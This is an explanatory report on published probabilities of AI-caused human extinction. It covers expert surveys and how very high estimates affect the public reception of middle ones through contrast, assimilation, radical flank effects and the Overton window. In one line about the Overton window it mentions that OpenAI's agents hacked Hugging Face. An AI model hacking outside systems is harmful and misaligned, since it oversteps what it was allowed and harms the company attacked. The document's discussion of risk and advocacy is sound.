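# How very high estimates of AI catastrophe affect the reception of lower ones

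## The published estimates and what "moderate" can mean

Since about 2023, many people who build artificial intelligence (AI), study it or campaign about it have said publicly how likely they think it is to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. This personal probability is informally called p(doom), a term that apparently began in a 2009 comment on the internet forum LessWrong and reached newspapers after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The estimates range from almost 0 to almost 100 percent. In this report, a high estimate is a published figure of about 50 to 99 percent, and a middle estimate is one of about 5 to 20 percent. People who give middle estimates often want governments to act, and they make their case to listeners who have also heard the high ones. The high estimates may help them, because 10 percent sounds restrained beside 95 percent, but may also hurt them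 if listeners conclude that people in this field make their numbers up.

Several new estimates appeared in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning that the leading companies were gambling with human lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on aligning AI with human values, backed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 percent within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill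 us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists two much higher figures, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. A year earlier, Axios had reported a 25 percent estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which is just above the middle band. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites estimates at both ends of the scale, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99 percent and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, at effectively zero.

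A list of famous names is a poor guide to what the field thinks. The best-known attempt to ask more widely is a series of surveys that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she recounts in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One question asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the 1,321 researchers who answered that wording gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, figures that Kestin and Soares (2026) use as a benchmark in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. People still quote the 5 percent, but it has been superseded by the next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. On the same general question, the median doubled to 10 percent and the mean rose to 18.3 percent, according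 to a Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

Answers varied widely around the median. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that the December 2024 answers were 1 percent at the 25th percentile, 10 at the 50th and 25 at the 75th, with the top quarter ranging up to 100. Only about a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks the survey underweights staff at the leading companies, who now publish less at the conferences from which it drew its names. Answers also depended on wording. In the 2023 round, two ways of asking when machines will be able to do all human work produced median dates some 69 years apart, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites as a framing effect. Wording had less effect on the extinction question, where between 38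 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, depending on the version they were asked.

| Who | When | Figure | Event | Time span and condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | by 2025 | 99% | existential catastrophe from AI | none | Field |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | 2025 | no figure: "everyone dies" | death of all humans | if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods | International Business Times |
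| Marcus Williams | Sept 2026 | 70% (second-hand) | human extinction | three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Klainerman |
| Geoffrey Irving | 2026 | about 50% | human extinction | no time span given; if artificial superintelligence is created | Klainerman; for the condition, Irving on X |
| Dario Amodei | Sept 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | Axios |
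| Evan Hubinger | Sept 2026 | over 10% | human extinction | next decade | Los Angeles Times |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Sept 2026 | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | within a decade | International Business Times |
| AI researchers, median | Dec 2024 | 10% | extinction or similar disempowerment | none | Portfolio |
| AI researchers, median (historical) | 2023 | 5% | extinction or similar disempowerment | none | Kestin and Soares |
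| Yann LeCun | by 2025 | effectively zero | existential catastrophe from AI | none | Field |

### Event, time span and condition

Hardly any two rows of the table answer the same question, partly because they cover different events. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "extinction" in the strict biological sense, so a disaster that killed billions would not count if anyone survived. The AI Impacts question is wider, since it also counts permanent disempowerment, and Amodei's phrase is wider again. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave about 50 percent to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20 percent to extinction as a result of building it. His estimate is therefore high or in the middle band depending on the event. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s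 human extinction warning*, quoted him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control, which is a different event again, since people might lose control and survive.

A high probability need not be alarming if the event is small enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62 percent, and the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) gave 70 percent. Readers who saw only the percentages would take them for high estimates. It is just as easy to mistake two equal percentages for the same estimate. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* puts Hinton's 10 percent next to a 10 percent from a panel of more than 270 experts, but the panel's figure is for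 over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years if safeguards do not improve.

The time span matters as much. Hubinger's figure covers ten years. If the danger continued at that rate, with a 10 percent chance of extinction in every decade, the chance by 2100 would be 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54 percent, and a middle estimate would have become a high one without any change of opinion. Hubinger need not accept this extension, because he may think that the danger lies mostly in the next few years. But a listener who compares his "over 10 percent" with an open-ended 50 percent is comparing the risk in one decade with the total risk. The bullet-point summary at the head of the Los Angeles Times article has "this decade" where Hubinger wrote of the next decade, which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

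Then there is the condition. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares, its president, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that catastrophe is close to certain if someone builds superhuman AI by present methods. That is a claim about what follows from building it. To get an overall probability one also needs the chance that anyone does:

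p(catastrophe) = p(built) × p(catastrophe if built) + p(not built) × p(catastrophe if not built)

Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 95 percent if superintelligence is built within ten years and at zero otherwise, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance of its being built in that time. Their overall ten-year figure is 0.95 × 0.20, or 19 percent, and they could honestly publish either 95 or 19. This kind of difference accounts for some of the gap between the high estimates and the middle ones. Yudkowsky and Soares evidently think superintelligence will probably be built unless governments forbid it, so their own overall figure would be far higher than 19 percent, and some of the gap between them and Hubinger is surely real disagreement. The gap between Yampolskiy and LeCun is almost all real disagreement, since no choice of time span turns effectively zero into 99 percent.

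A moderate estimate can also be a high one that someone has lowered because others disagree. In June 2024, Hinton said that his independent impression of the risk was above 50 percent, but that he came down to 10 to 20 percent once he took other people's views into account.

### Moderate by whose standard

If "moderate" means close to the centre of informed opinion, 10 percent is moderate, because it is the researchers' median. A person who asks a chatbot will probably get a similar figure. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10.0 percent, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The paper warns against treating these as independent judgments, since the models are likely to repeat expert polls in their training data.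 Even so, a listener looking for a normal value may accept 10 percent.

Whether an estimate seems moderate depends on the group it is compared with. At a 2026 summit for leading figures in work on existential risk, the 59 attendees who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median estimate of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people at a Harvard book talk before anyone had spoken, asking them to assume largely unimpeded development, and the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. A speaker with a middle estimate would have seemed optimistic to that audience but would seem alarmist in LeCun's company.

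A central estimate can still be alarming. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10 percent or more and calls this absurdly high, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The Harvard questionnaire labelled the answer "5–20%" as "unlikely". Both descriptions are fair. Perceived moderation is what matters for the effect of high estimates. It means how reasonable and unextreme a listener finds an estimate, its speaker or a proposal, whatever its merits. A listener could see someone who gives a 10 percent estimate as sober and also find a 10 percent risk intolerable, which is presumably what such speakers hope for.

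### What a number can change in a listener

Hearing an estimate can change a listener's own estimate of the risk, their opinion of the speaker, and their willingness to support a proposal, such as a licensing law or a slower pace of development. People who argue about whether high estimates help or harm tend to treat these effects as one, though any of them can occur without the others.

Even among experts, believing that AI poses a serious risk does not always mean supporting a slowdown. Of the 111 experts Field surveyed, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. In the AI Impacts round of December 2024, 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment. When asked which global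 pace of development would make them most optimistic, only 34 percent chose a slower one, and the same share chose a faster one. If the same mix of people answered both questions, at least a third of those who gave 10 percent or more did not want a slowdown. But 72 percent favoured more research on AI safety, so support depends heavily on the proposal. It may also depend on when researchers are asked. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, although that survey put a different question to different people and so cannot prove that researchers changed their minds.

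Researchers in this area most often leave out the audience's opinion of the speaker. Kestin and Soares asked their audience for a probability and whether they agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, but not what they thought of Soares. Yet much of the public quarrel is about what people think of the speakers. Field mentions "doomer" as name-calling in online debate, and the word labels a person. Someone can sincerely call a speaker a doomer and still come away from the argument a little more worried than before.

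### Anchoring, contrast and assimilation

One way an extreme case can change a judgment is through what psychologists call anchoring, in which people's estimates tend to move toward a number they have just considered. A stallholder asks one visitor whether a pumpkin weighs more or less than 60 kilograms, and asks another whether it weighs more or less than 10. When both then guess the weight, the visitor who heard 60 will tend to guess higher. Experimenters have produced this effect with many kinds of quantity.

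A contrast effect occurs when comparing something with a more extreme case makes it seem less extreme. A driver who has just left the motorway finds 50 kilometres an hour slow, though the same speed felt brisk leaving the village that morning. Assimilation is the opposite effect, in which people judge something as more like the extreme case they group it with. When a quiet student moves into a house known for loud parties, the neighbours expect her to be noisy too.

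Anchoring, in this sense, changes the listener's own estimate. Contrast and assimilation here change how the listener judges someone else's estimate, or the person who gave it. The effects can therefore occur at the same time and in different directions. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a listener would have put the risk at 2 percent. She hears a man on the radio put it at 99 percent, decides he is a crank, and thinks less of him than she did before. But when a pollster calls that evening, she answers 6 percent. The man's statement has raised her own estimate and lowered her opinion of him.

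The next day she hears a second speaker give 10 percent and ask for a licensing law. Through contrast, this speaker may seem sensible to her. Her own move from 2 to 6 percent also helps him or her, because 10 is now closer to what she believes. Through assimilation, she may instead place the speaker in the same camp as yesterday's and stop listening, while still believing her 6 percent. Either way, she might back the law because of the 6 percent alone, whatever she thinks of the people who propose it, or oppose it because the man who gave 99 percent wants it too.

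## The case that high estimates make lower ones look sober

Some people who follow the AI debate expect contrast to be the stronger effect. Simon Lermen, who writes on AI safety, states in *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* that someone who wants a sensible opinion to become acceptable can support a more radical position, and "in comparison, the sensible opinion will appear moderate". By this reasoning, an estimate of 95 percent would make one of 10 percent look sober.

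The argument is that listeners have no settled standard for this kind of risk, so they go by what others say. Plane crash rates can be looked up, but there is no such record for catastrophes caused by superintelligent AI. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, describes this habit in her 2026 essay *Overton window shift amnesia*. She writes that most people do not work out what is acceptable from first principles alone: "We take the temperature of the culture around us". They remember where they stand relative to others, such as being kinder than average, and apply that to whatever standard is current. Her main example is gay marriage, which almost none of the older people she knew supported in 2000, and she expects opinion on pausing AI to shift in the same way.

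If people judge this way, the claims they happen to hear matter a great deal. Suppose a listener has heard estimates of 0, 1 and 10 percent, and 10 is the alarming one. If she then hears 50 and 95, 10 becomes the middle of the five, although she has no new evidence for it. The speaker who gave the 10 percent estimate also gains, because he can now publicly disagree with people more worried than he is, which makes him look careful.

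The last step in the argument extends the effect from speakers to the laws they want. If the people with high estimates ask for a worldwide ban on superintelligence and the industry asks for no rules, a licensing law looks like the middle option. People often prefer a middle option (the compromise effect), and they may agree more readily to a small request after refusing a large one (door-in-the-face).

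None of this requires listeners to believe the 95 percent estimate, or even to change their own, so the high estimates could be badly wrong and still help lower ones look sober.

### The Overton window

People who make this argument usually invoke the Overton window, which in the AI debate means the range of positions a person can voice without losing respectability. The original idea was narrower. Joseph Overton, a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, developed it in the mid-1990s to explain why politicians back some policies and never others. The centre illustrates it with a range of education policies, from no government role at all to requiring every child to attend a federal school. Politicians support only policies from a stretch in between, because they would risk losing votes by backing the rest. Overton died in 2003, and his colleagues named the window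 after him, as Lehman (2009), then the centre's president, recalls.

The original window therefore describes what politicians can safely support, which may differ from what they believe. Nate Soares reports that some members of Congress praised his and Yudkowsky's book in private but would not endorse it publicly. If he is right, those members already thought the risk was serious but did not feel safe saying so. A change in what counts as respectable could make them feel safe enough to speak without changing anybody's estimate.

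The originators of the Overton window are cautious about whether anyone can move it on purpose. The Mackinac Center says that it moves mostly through slow changes in social norms, a process "not easily controlled from on high", and that politicians rarely shift it by endorsing something outside it. Lehman, in *The Overton Window*, is more hopeful about advocates outside the legislature, though he calls the model "imperfect but helpful". Neither claims that voicing an extreme idea makes a milder one acceptable. That claim was added later, and the Mackinac Center's *Lehman Talks Overton* says that people often use the term incorrectly.

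The window is also a metaphor with no unit of measurement. Observers infer its position from what politicians and journalists are willing to say, so they may well notice that it has moved without being able to tell why. In September 2026 Fortune (2026) judged the window "more open than ever" to talk of an AI apocalypse. Jacob Coxon's resignation post had passed 100 million views within days, against 6.1 million for a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024. The high estimates that Yudkowsky and others repeated in the meantime could explain the change, but Leong (2026), in *What should the EA community be doing now*, had already given a different explanation in July. He thought the window had been blown open when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One reader replied that the hack was the first AI development his mother had heard of.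 Leong also pointed out that an earlier opening, after the launch of ChatGPT, did not last.

Page views measure attention, and some of those 100 million may have come from people who thought Coxon was absurd. To show that high estimates make middle ones more acceptable, someone would have to compare listeners who heard a high estimate with similar listeners who did not.

### Haines and the civil rights movement

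The historical evidence for the argument comes mainly from the sociologist Herbert Haines. In 1975 Jo Freeman had used the phrase "radical flank" for revolutionary women's groups that made other feminists look respectable by comparison. Haines looked for a similar effect in the American civil rights movement. In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970* (1988), he argued that growing radicalism had helped the mainstream organisations to succeed, although many people believed that black militants had provoked a white backlash and set the movement back.

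Haines's main evidence was the income that seven organisations received between 1952 and 1970 from outside sources, such as foundations, churches, companies and government. He arranged the organisations from moderate to radical, with the National Urban League at the moderate end, next to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee at the radical end. According to *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of Haines's book, the moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the income of the movement as a whole rose dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965 the two most radical groups began to lose income. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased the moderates' funding.

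Haines also looked at legislation. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and two other major laws during a racial crisis in which many black Americans seemed to be giving up on gradual, legal methods. The laws met long-standing demands of the NAACP and the Urban League, such as integrated schools and protected voting rights. He inferred that officials who had to choose between radical and moderate demands chose the moderate ones.

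The NAACP had itself once seemed radical. Perhaps the most useful lesson for the argument about AI is that the public can come to see a group as moderate because more radical ones have appeared. Haines counted even Martin Luther King's organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, among the more radical groups.

The evidence has large gaps. Morgan notes that 46 percent of the income figures were estimated or missing. King's organisation and the Congress of Racial Equality refused to disclose their complete accounts, but the moderates' records were much fuller, so the rise in moderate income is fairly secure. It is less certain that the radicals caused it. Haines studied one movement in one country, and donors might have given more to the NAACP in the 1960s because civil rights was in the news every week, whether or not the radicals made it look respectable. Morgan also objects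 that Haines credits the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers with pushing people towards the moderates but leaves both out of his income analysis. The Panthers also fit poorly into the legislative part of the argument, because they formed only in 1966, after all four laws had passed.

Even if Haines was right that the radicals helped, contrast may not have been the reason. A government that fears disorder may try to end it by making concessions to moderates, even if it finds them no more reasonable than before. A published probability cannot create that kind of pressure the way riots and mass protests can, so if fear of disorder got the civil rights laws passed, the history gives little support to the argument about estimates. The rise in donations is more consistent with contrast, though Haines measured how much donors gave, not what they thought of the recipients.

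### Who makes the argument about AI

In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025), by Alys Key, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, says a radical flank can have either of two effects. It can raise the salience of a topic so that "all boats rise", or it can tarnish the whole movement, particularly if people turn violent. Her example of the first is Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads. The public disliked its methods, but home insulation became a much more prominent issue, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Such attention could help moderates even if nobody thought they looked any more sensible.

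Social Change Lab has also made the contrast argument to effective altruists, whose community supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety. It wrote for them because it found many were sceptical of radical tactics and feared they might taint a field. It drew on Haines and its own survey about climate protesters, and treated the positive radical flank effect and shifting the Overton window as two names for the same strategy.

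A PauseAI volunteer is the clearest example among AI campaigners of someone who expects this effect without making it his reason for speaking. He was replying to Buck Shlegeris's *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, which calls people who want costly restrictions on AI development "radicals" and those who look for cheap safety measures that companies might adopt "moderates". The volunteer thought that radicals prepare an audience to be persuaded by moderates. But he said that he was giving his real position, and that the effect only made him worry less about doing harm if he turned out to be wrong.

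PauseAI as an organisation goes further. One attendee's *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* lists "Overton window shifting" as part of PauseAI's strategy, along with nonviolence and lobbying for a treaty. In a 2026 post, PauseAI also claims that the organised public it is building would help "any serious safety policy, not just a pause". It argues that visible, organised groups change what is politically possible for policymakers, so the help would come more from political weight than from contrast. Elmore also wants to move the window, but towards a pause, and a milder law that passed because a pause seemed too extreme would presumably disappoint her. Lermen comes closest to describing a tactic that others could use, because a person could support a radical position without holding it. But he is not simply recommending this, since much of his post is about an inverse effect, in which a new moderate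 position makes an existing one look radical.

Many people with high estimates publish them because they believe them. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) urges people to say what they think, loudly and often. In a reply beneath the post, Soares adds that someone who leans towards 90 percent or more should not sound unsure for fear of looking overconfident to people at 25 percent. He also writes of "breaking open the Overton window", and wants the danger of extinction itself to become a respectable concern. That would help someone who says 10 percent, though not in the way Lermen describes. For Lermen, the high estimate can stay outside the window and make lower ones look moderate by contrast, whereas Soares wants to bring it inside, which would put the lower estimates well within bounds.

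Soares's evidence is how people received the book before it came out. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, five of whom praised it strongly, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, endorsed it. The blog post *Waking up to AGI* (2025) took this as a sign that views long on the edge of acceptable belief were becoming more accepted. But most of the elected officials and AI workers they approached declined to comment. The endorsements suggest that some influential people will listen to a very alarming claim, but we can't infer from them how those people would have judged a 10 percent claim if they hadn't heard the more alarming one.

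Soares also gives a reason to doubt the last step of the argument, that a modest law will look like the middle course. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares thinks its mildness made politicians suspicious, because people who truly expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. If he is right, listeners judge a proposal against its supporters' stated beliefs as well as against rival proposals. Supporters with middle estimates are less exposed to that suspicion, although annual reports are also a weak response to a 10 percent chance of extinction. A friend of his who helped draft the bill thought it might have become law if it had been a little weaker, and Soares concedes that the episode fits either explanation, that the bill was too weak or that it was too strong.

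### Comparing speakers or grouping them

The argument works only if listeners contrast the speakers rather than group them together. Grandy and Hiatt, who study how organisations respond to activists, attribute helpful radical flank effects to this kind of contrast, and harmful ones to audiences lumping moderates in with radicals. Listeners can probably tell a group that blocks motorways from one that writes to ministers, but they may find it harder to distinguish two AI researchers who both warn of extinction and whose only obvious difference is the probability they give it.

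The argument also assumes that extreme beliefs work the same way as extreme tactics. Haines's definition in *Radical Flank Effects* allows this. It classes a group as radical or moderate by how legitimate outsiders find its objectives, rhetoric and tactics, and a 95 percent estimate could count as radical rhetoric. The content of a position also seems to have mattered in some cases. Dana Cloud argues that the militant group GetEQUAL helped the mainstream campaign for same-sex marriage in the United States partly by stretching the idea of equality. Writers on radical flanks also cite BP, which seemed moderate in 1997 when it acknowledged that humans were changing the climate, because ExxonMobil still rejected the idea.

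Still, rejecting a probability is different from resenting a roadblock. A driver stuck behind climate protesters can hate the roadblock and accept everything they say about the climate, so she has no reason to think worse of a charity that says the same thing politely. A listener who rejects a 95 percent estimate is rejecting a claim about the same quantity that the 10 percent speaker is trying to estimate. If she decides the first speaker had no good way of arriving at his number, she may well ask how the second arrived at his.

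## The case that high estimates damage lower ones, or are sidelined by them

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a good way to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe, whether the estimate is 10 percent or 99 percent. They write that if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence. They believe people have forgotten to ask for it in the AI debate because a percentage looks like the result of a calculation.

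### Numbers without a method

Most risk estimates come from counting past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, a group forecasters call a reference class. Nobody can say exactly which drivers are similar enough, but a different choice might change the estimate by only about 20 percent. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, and those are the main unknowns.

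A reliable theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has destroyed a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also calculate how much dust would ruin agriculture worldwide. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

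That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which a listener might trust if the forecaster had often been right before. But skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and it is hard to tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to show that the other was better. The number grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the lowest probability the first will report, so with a minimum of 10 percent it falls to about ten thousand. Few people will ever make even that many forecasts, and a forecast of extinction could not be scored if it came true.

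The estimates vary widely, as one would expect if there is no agreed method. In the Forecasting Research Institute's months-long 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The organisers offered money for persuading other participants, but few people changed their minds.

None of those figures is a high estimate. The argument would count against a 10 percent estimate even if Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky had never given theirs. As ratios, the estimates differ most at the low end, since 12 percent is 48 times 0.25 percent, while 99 percent is only about eight times 12 percent. But most listeners probably think in percentage points, so the gap between 12 and 99 percent looks enormous to them. The high estimates make the disagreement much easier to notice and to mock.

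Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 10 percent chance of extinction over a few decades would make AI a top priority for society, if the figure were credible. But they argue that a government has to justify restrictions to the people they burden, such as those who benefit from openly released AI models, and can't do that with a guess. They want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk turns out to be negligible. A campaigner who wanted companies to report accidents, for example, could accept all their criticism of the estimate and still make the proposal.

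Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary and that it would make the risk worse. In the essay, they answer part of this objection by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defended the forecasters more directly in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, arguing that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful, including for policy.

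Others have tried to supply the missing method. Cappelen's *AI Survival Stories* (2026) derives rough estimates of p(doom) from a taxonomy of possible scenarios. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025), Robins tried to state all his assumptions, though he was not confident that his answer was right.

Writing out the steps behind an estimate shows readers which one to dispute, but it does not necessarily bring estimates closer together. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong in turn. Someone who gives each a 60 percent chance, once the earlier ones have happened, gets about 8 percent (0.6^5). Someone who gives each a 90 percent chance gets about 59 percent. The first is a middle estimate and the second a high one, and a critic can still ask where the 60 and the 90 came from.

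### One label for 10 and 99 percent

When Hubinger's "over 10 percent" spread in September 2026, several commentators made much the same objection less politely. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* imagines AI researchers introducing themselves by their numbers: "I'm an under 10% guy; I'm an over 10% guy; I'm a 50+ guy!" The writer likens this to a late-night dormitory conversation and asks where on earth the estimates come from. He gives the 10 percent people no credit for being lower than the 50 percent people, and if anything treats the variety of answers as part of the joke.

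Yet the same post warns readers not to dismiss the researchers as merely trying to scare people, and takes seriously that they are building systems that often do things they did not intend. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* similarly calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" but says it would be unwise to discount the fears completely. These writers no longer find the numbers credible, but they still give the danger some credence. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) is harsher and treats the idea of extinction by AI as an ideological distraction from the growing power of technology companies.

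People with middle estimates sometimes help the critics. Hinton, who has put the risk at 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him in a list with Yampolskiy, at 99.99 percent, and Elon Musk, at about 20, and says there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

Journalists also use one word, "doomers", for people whose estimates are far apart. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* explains what "so-called doomers" fear, and its examples of worried people include Hubinger, who puts the risk at over 10 percent, and Amodei, who puts it at 25. The Los Angeles Times also explained Hubinger's warning by referring to what "AI doomers" had long worried about. Readers may learn from the word that these people share a fear, but not that some of them think humanity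 will probably survive.

Gary Marcus's treatment of Coxon is the clearest case of one speaker being criticized for another's argument. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI companies, grouped Coxon with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares, and the open letter that called for a pause in AI development, labeling them all "Doomers". Coxon had not published an argument for how AI would kill everyone, so Marcus presumed that Coxon relied on an argument like the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and repeated his objections to that book.

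News coverage can also attribute a person's estimate to their employer. Hubinger wrote that he "personally" put the risk above 10 percent, and The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) presented this as an admission by his employer, Anthropic.

It is harder to show that the high estimates caused any of this. Most of these critics reject the 10 percent estimate on its own merits, and might have done so even if nobody had ever estimated 99 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Both reactions are evidence against the idea that years of higher estimates had made 10 percent sound moderate. But many of these people had presumably never heard the higher estimates, since the article mainly reports that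 millions had only just discovered that AI researchers calculate such odds.

### Crying wolf

A further worry is that if people hear for ten years that everyone is about to die, and the catastrophe doesn't come, they may ignore later warnings about AI, including modest ones. In the fable, the villagers ignore the boy when the wolf is real because his earlier alarms were false.

A decade without catastrophe doesn't refute a 10 percent warning, because a 10 percent chance of catastrophe implies a 90 percent chance of none. Suppose a listener thinks two estimates of the chance of catastrophe in the next ten years, 10 percent and 0.1 percent, are equally likely to be right. If the ten years pass safely, her confidence in the 10 percent estimate should fall only from 50 percent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999), or about 47 percent. If the two estimates were instead 10 percent and 99 percent, her confidence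 in the 99 percent estimate should fall from 50 percent to about 1 percent.

So a decade without catastrophe should discredit the speaker with the high estimate and barely affect the one with the lower estimate, provided the listener keeps them apart. If she remembers only that the doomers were wrong, she will blame both. She may also forget how they worded their warnings. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Marcus replied under a headline denying that it *will*. In 2031 a reader might easily remember Coxon as having predicted it. Yudkowsky and Soares could keep most of their credibility, however, because their claim is about what happens if someone builds superhuman AI, and perhaps nobody will have done so by then.

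But if ten safe years would hardly count against an estimate, sceptics have little reason to trust it in the meantime. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Narayanan and Kapoor advise forecasting nearer events, such as the effect of AI on employment, on which people can build up a track record. This would not validate anyone's probability of extinction, but it might give listeners a reason to trust some forecasters more than others.

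### When looking moderate is a loss

Some people with high estimates have nearly the opposite complaint. They expect the public to tell the speakers apart quite well and to side with the one with the lower estimate, who is in their view wrong.

In *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, Lermen proposes an inverse effect, in which a new moderate position makes an existing one look radical. He presents it as a possible tactic, since someone can push a position out of respectable debate by inventing a milder one.

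Lermen illustrates this with a group of treasure hunters in a cave where stones have begun to fall from the ceiling. The reckless want to go deeper, and others want to turn back at once. The moderates propose helmets and a slower pace, and ask everyone not to be distracted by "the cave doomers". When a large rock falls, the group might have decided to leave, but instead the moderates finally persuade the reckless to wear helmets.

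In terms of estimates, adding 10 percent to a debate between 0 and 95 percent makes 95 percent look extreme. Other people count on the same contrast to help the 10 percent speaker. They disagree with Lermen about which position deserves the help, and that depends on how likely the cave is to collapse, which he has decided in advance in the parable. The parable also gives no evidence that real audiences behave like the treasure hunters.

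Soares worries more about speakers who tone themselves down. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he recalls a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official, who was already more worried than the guests had dared to sound, replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

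Soares believes that listeners notice embarrassment and treat the danger of extinction as shameful if the speaker does. He also believes that a softened message may not get through. His examples are Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J. D. Vance, who said it would entrench the established companies. Soares concludes from such remarks that politicians mistook California's SB 1047 for an attempt to regulate a normal industry. If he is right, people who present the danger modestly to seem reasonable may succeed, but their listeners may not realize that the warning is about extinction.

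One dinner is weak evidence, and Soares says he cannot share all the details of such conversations. The friend who helped draft SB 1047 points out that even if bluntness worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023. Soares accepts that arrogance and overconfidence can provoke a backlash, and says that his advice is about what people say, not their tone.

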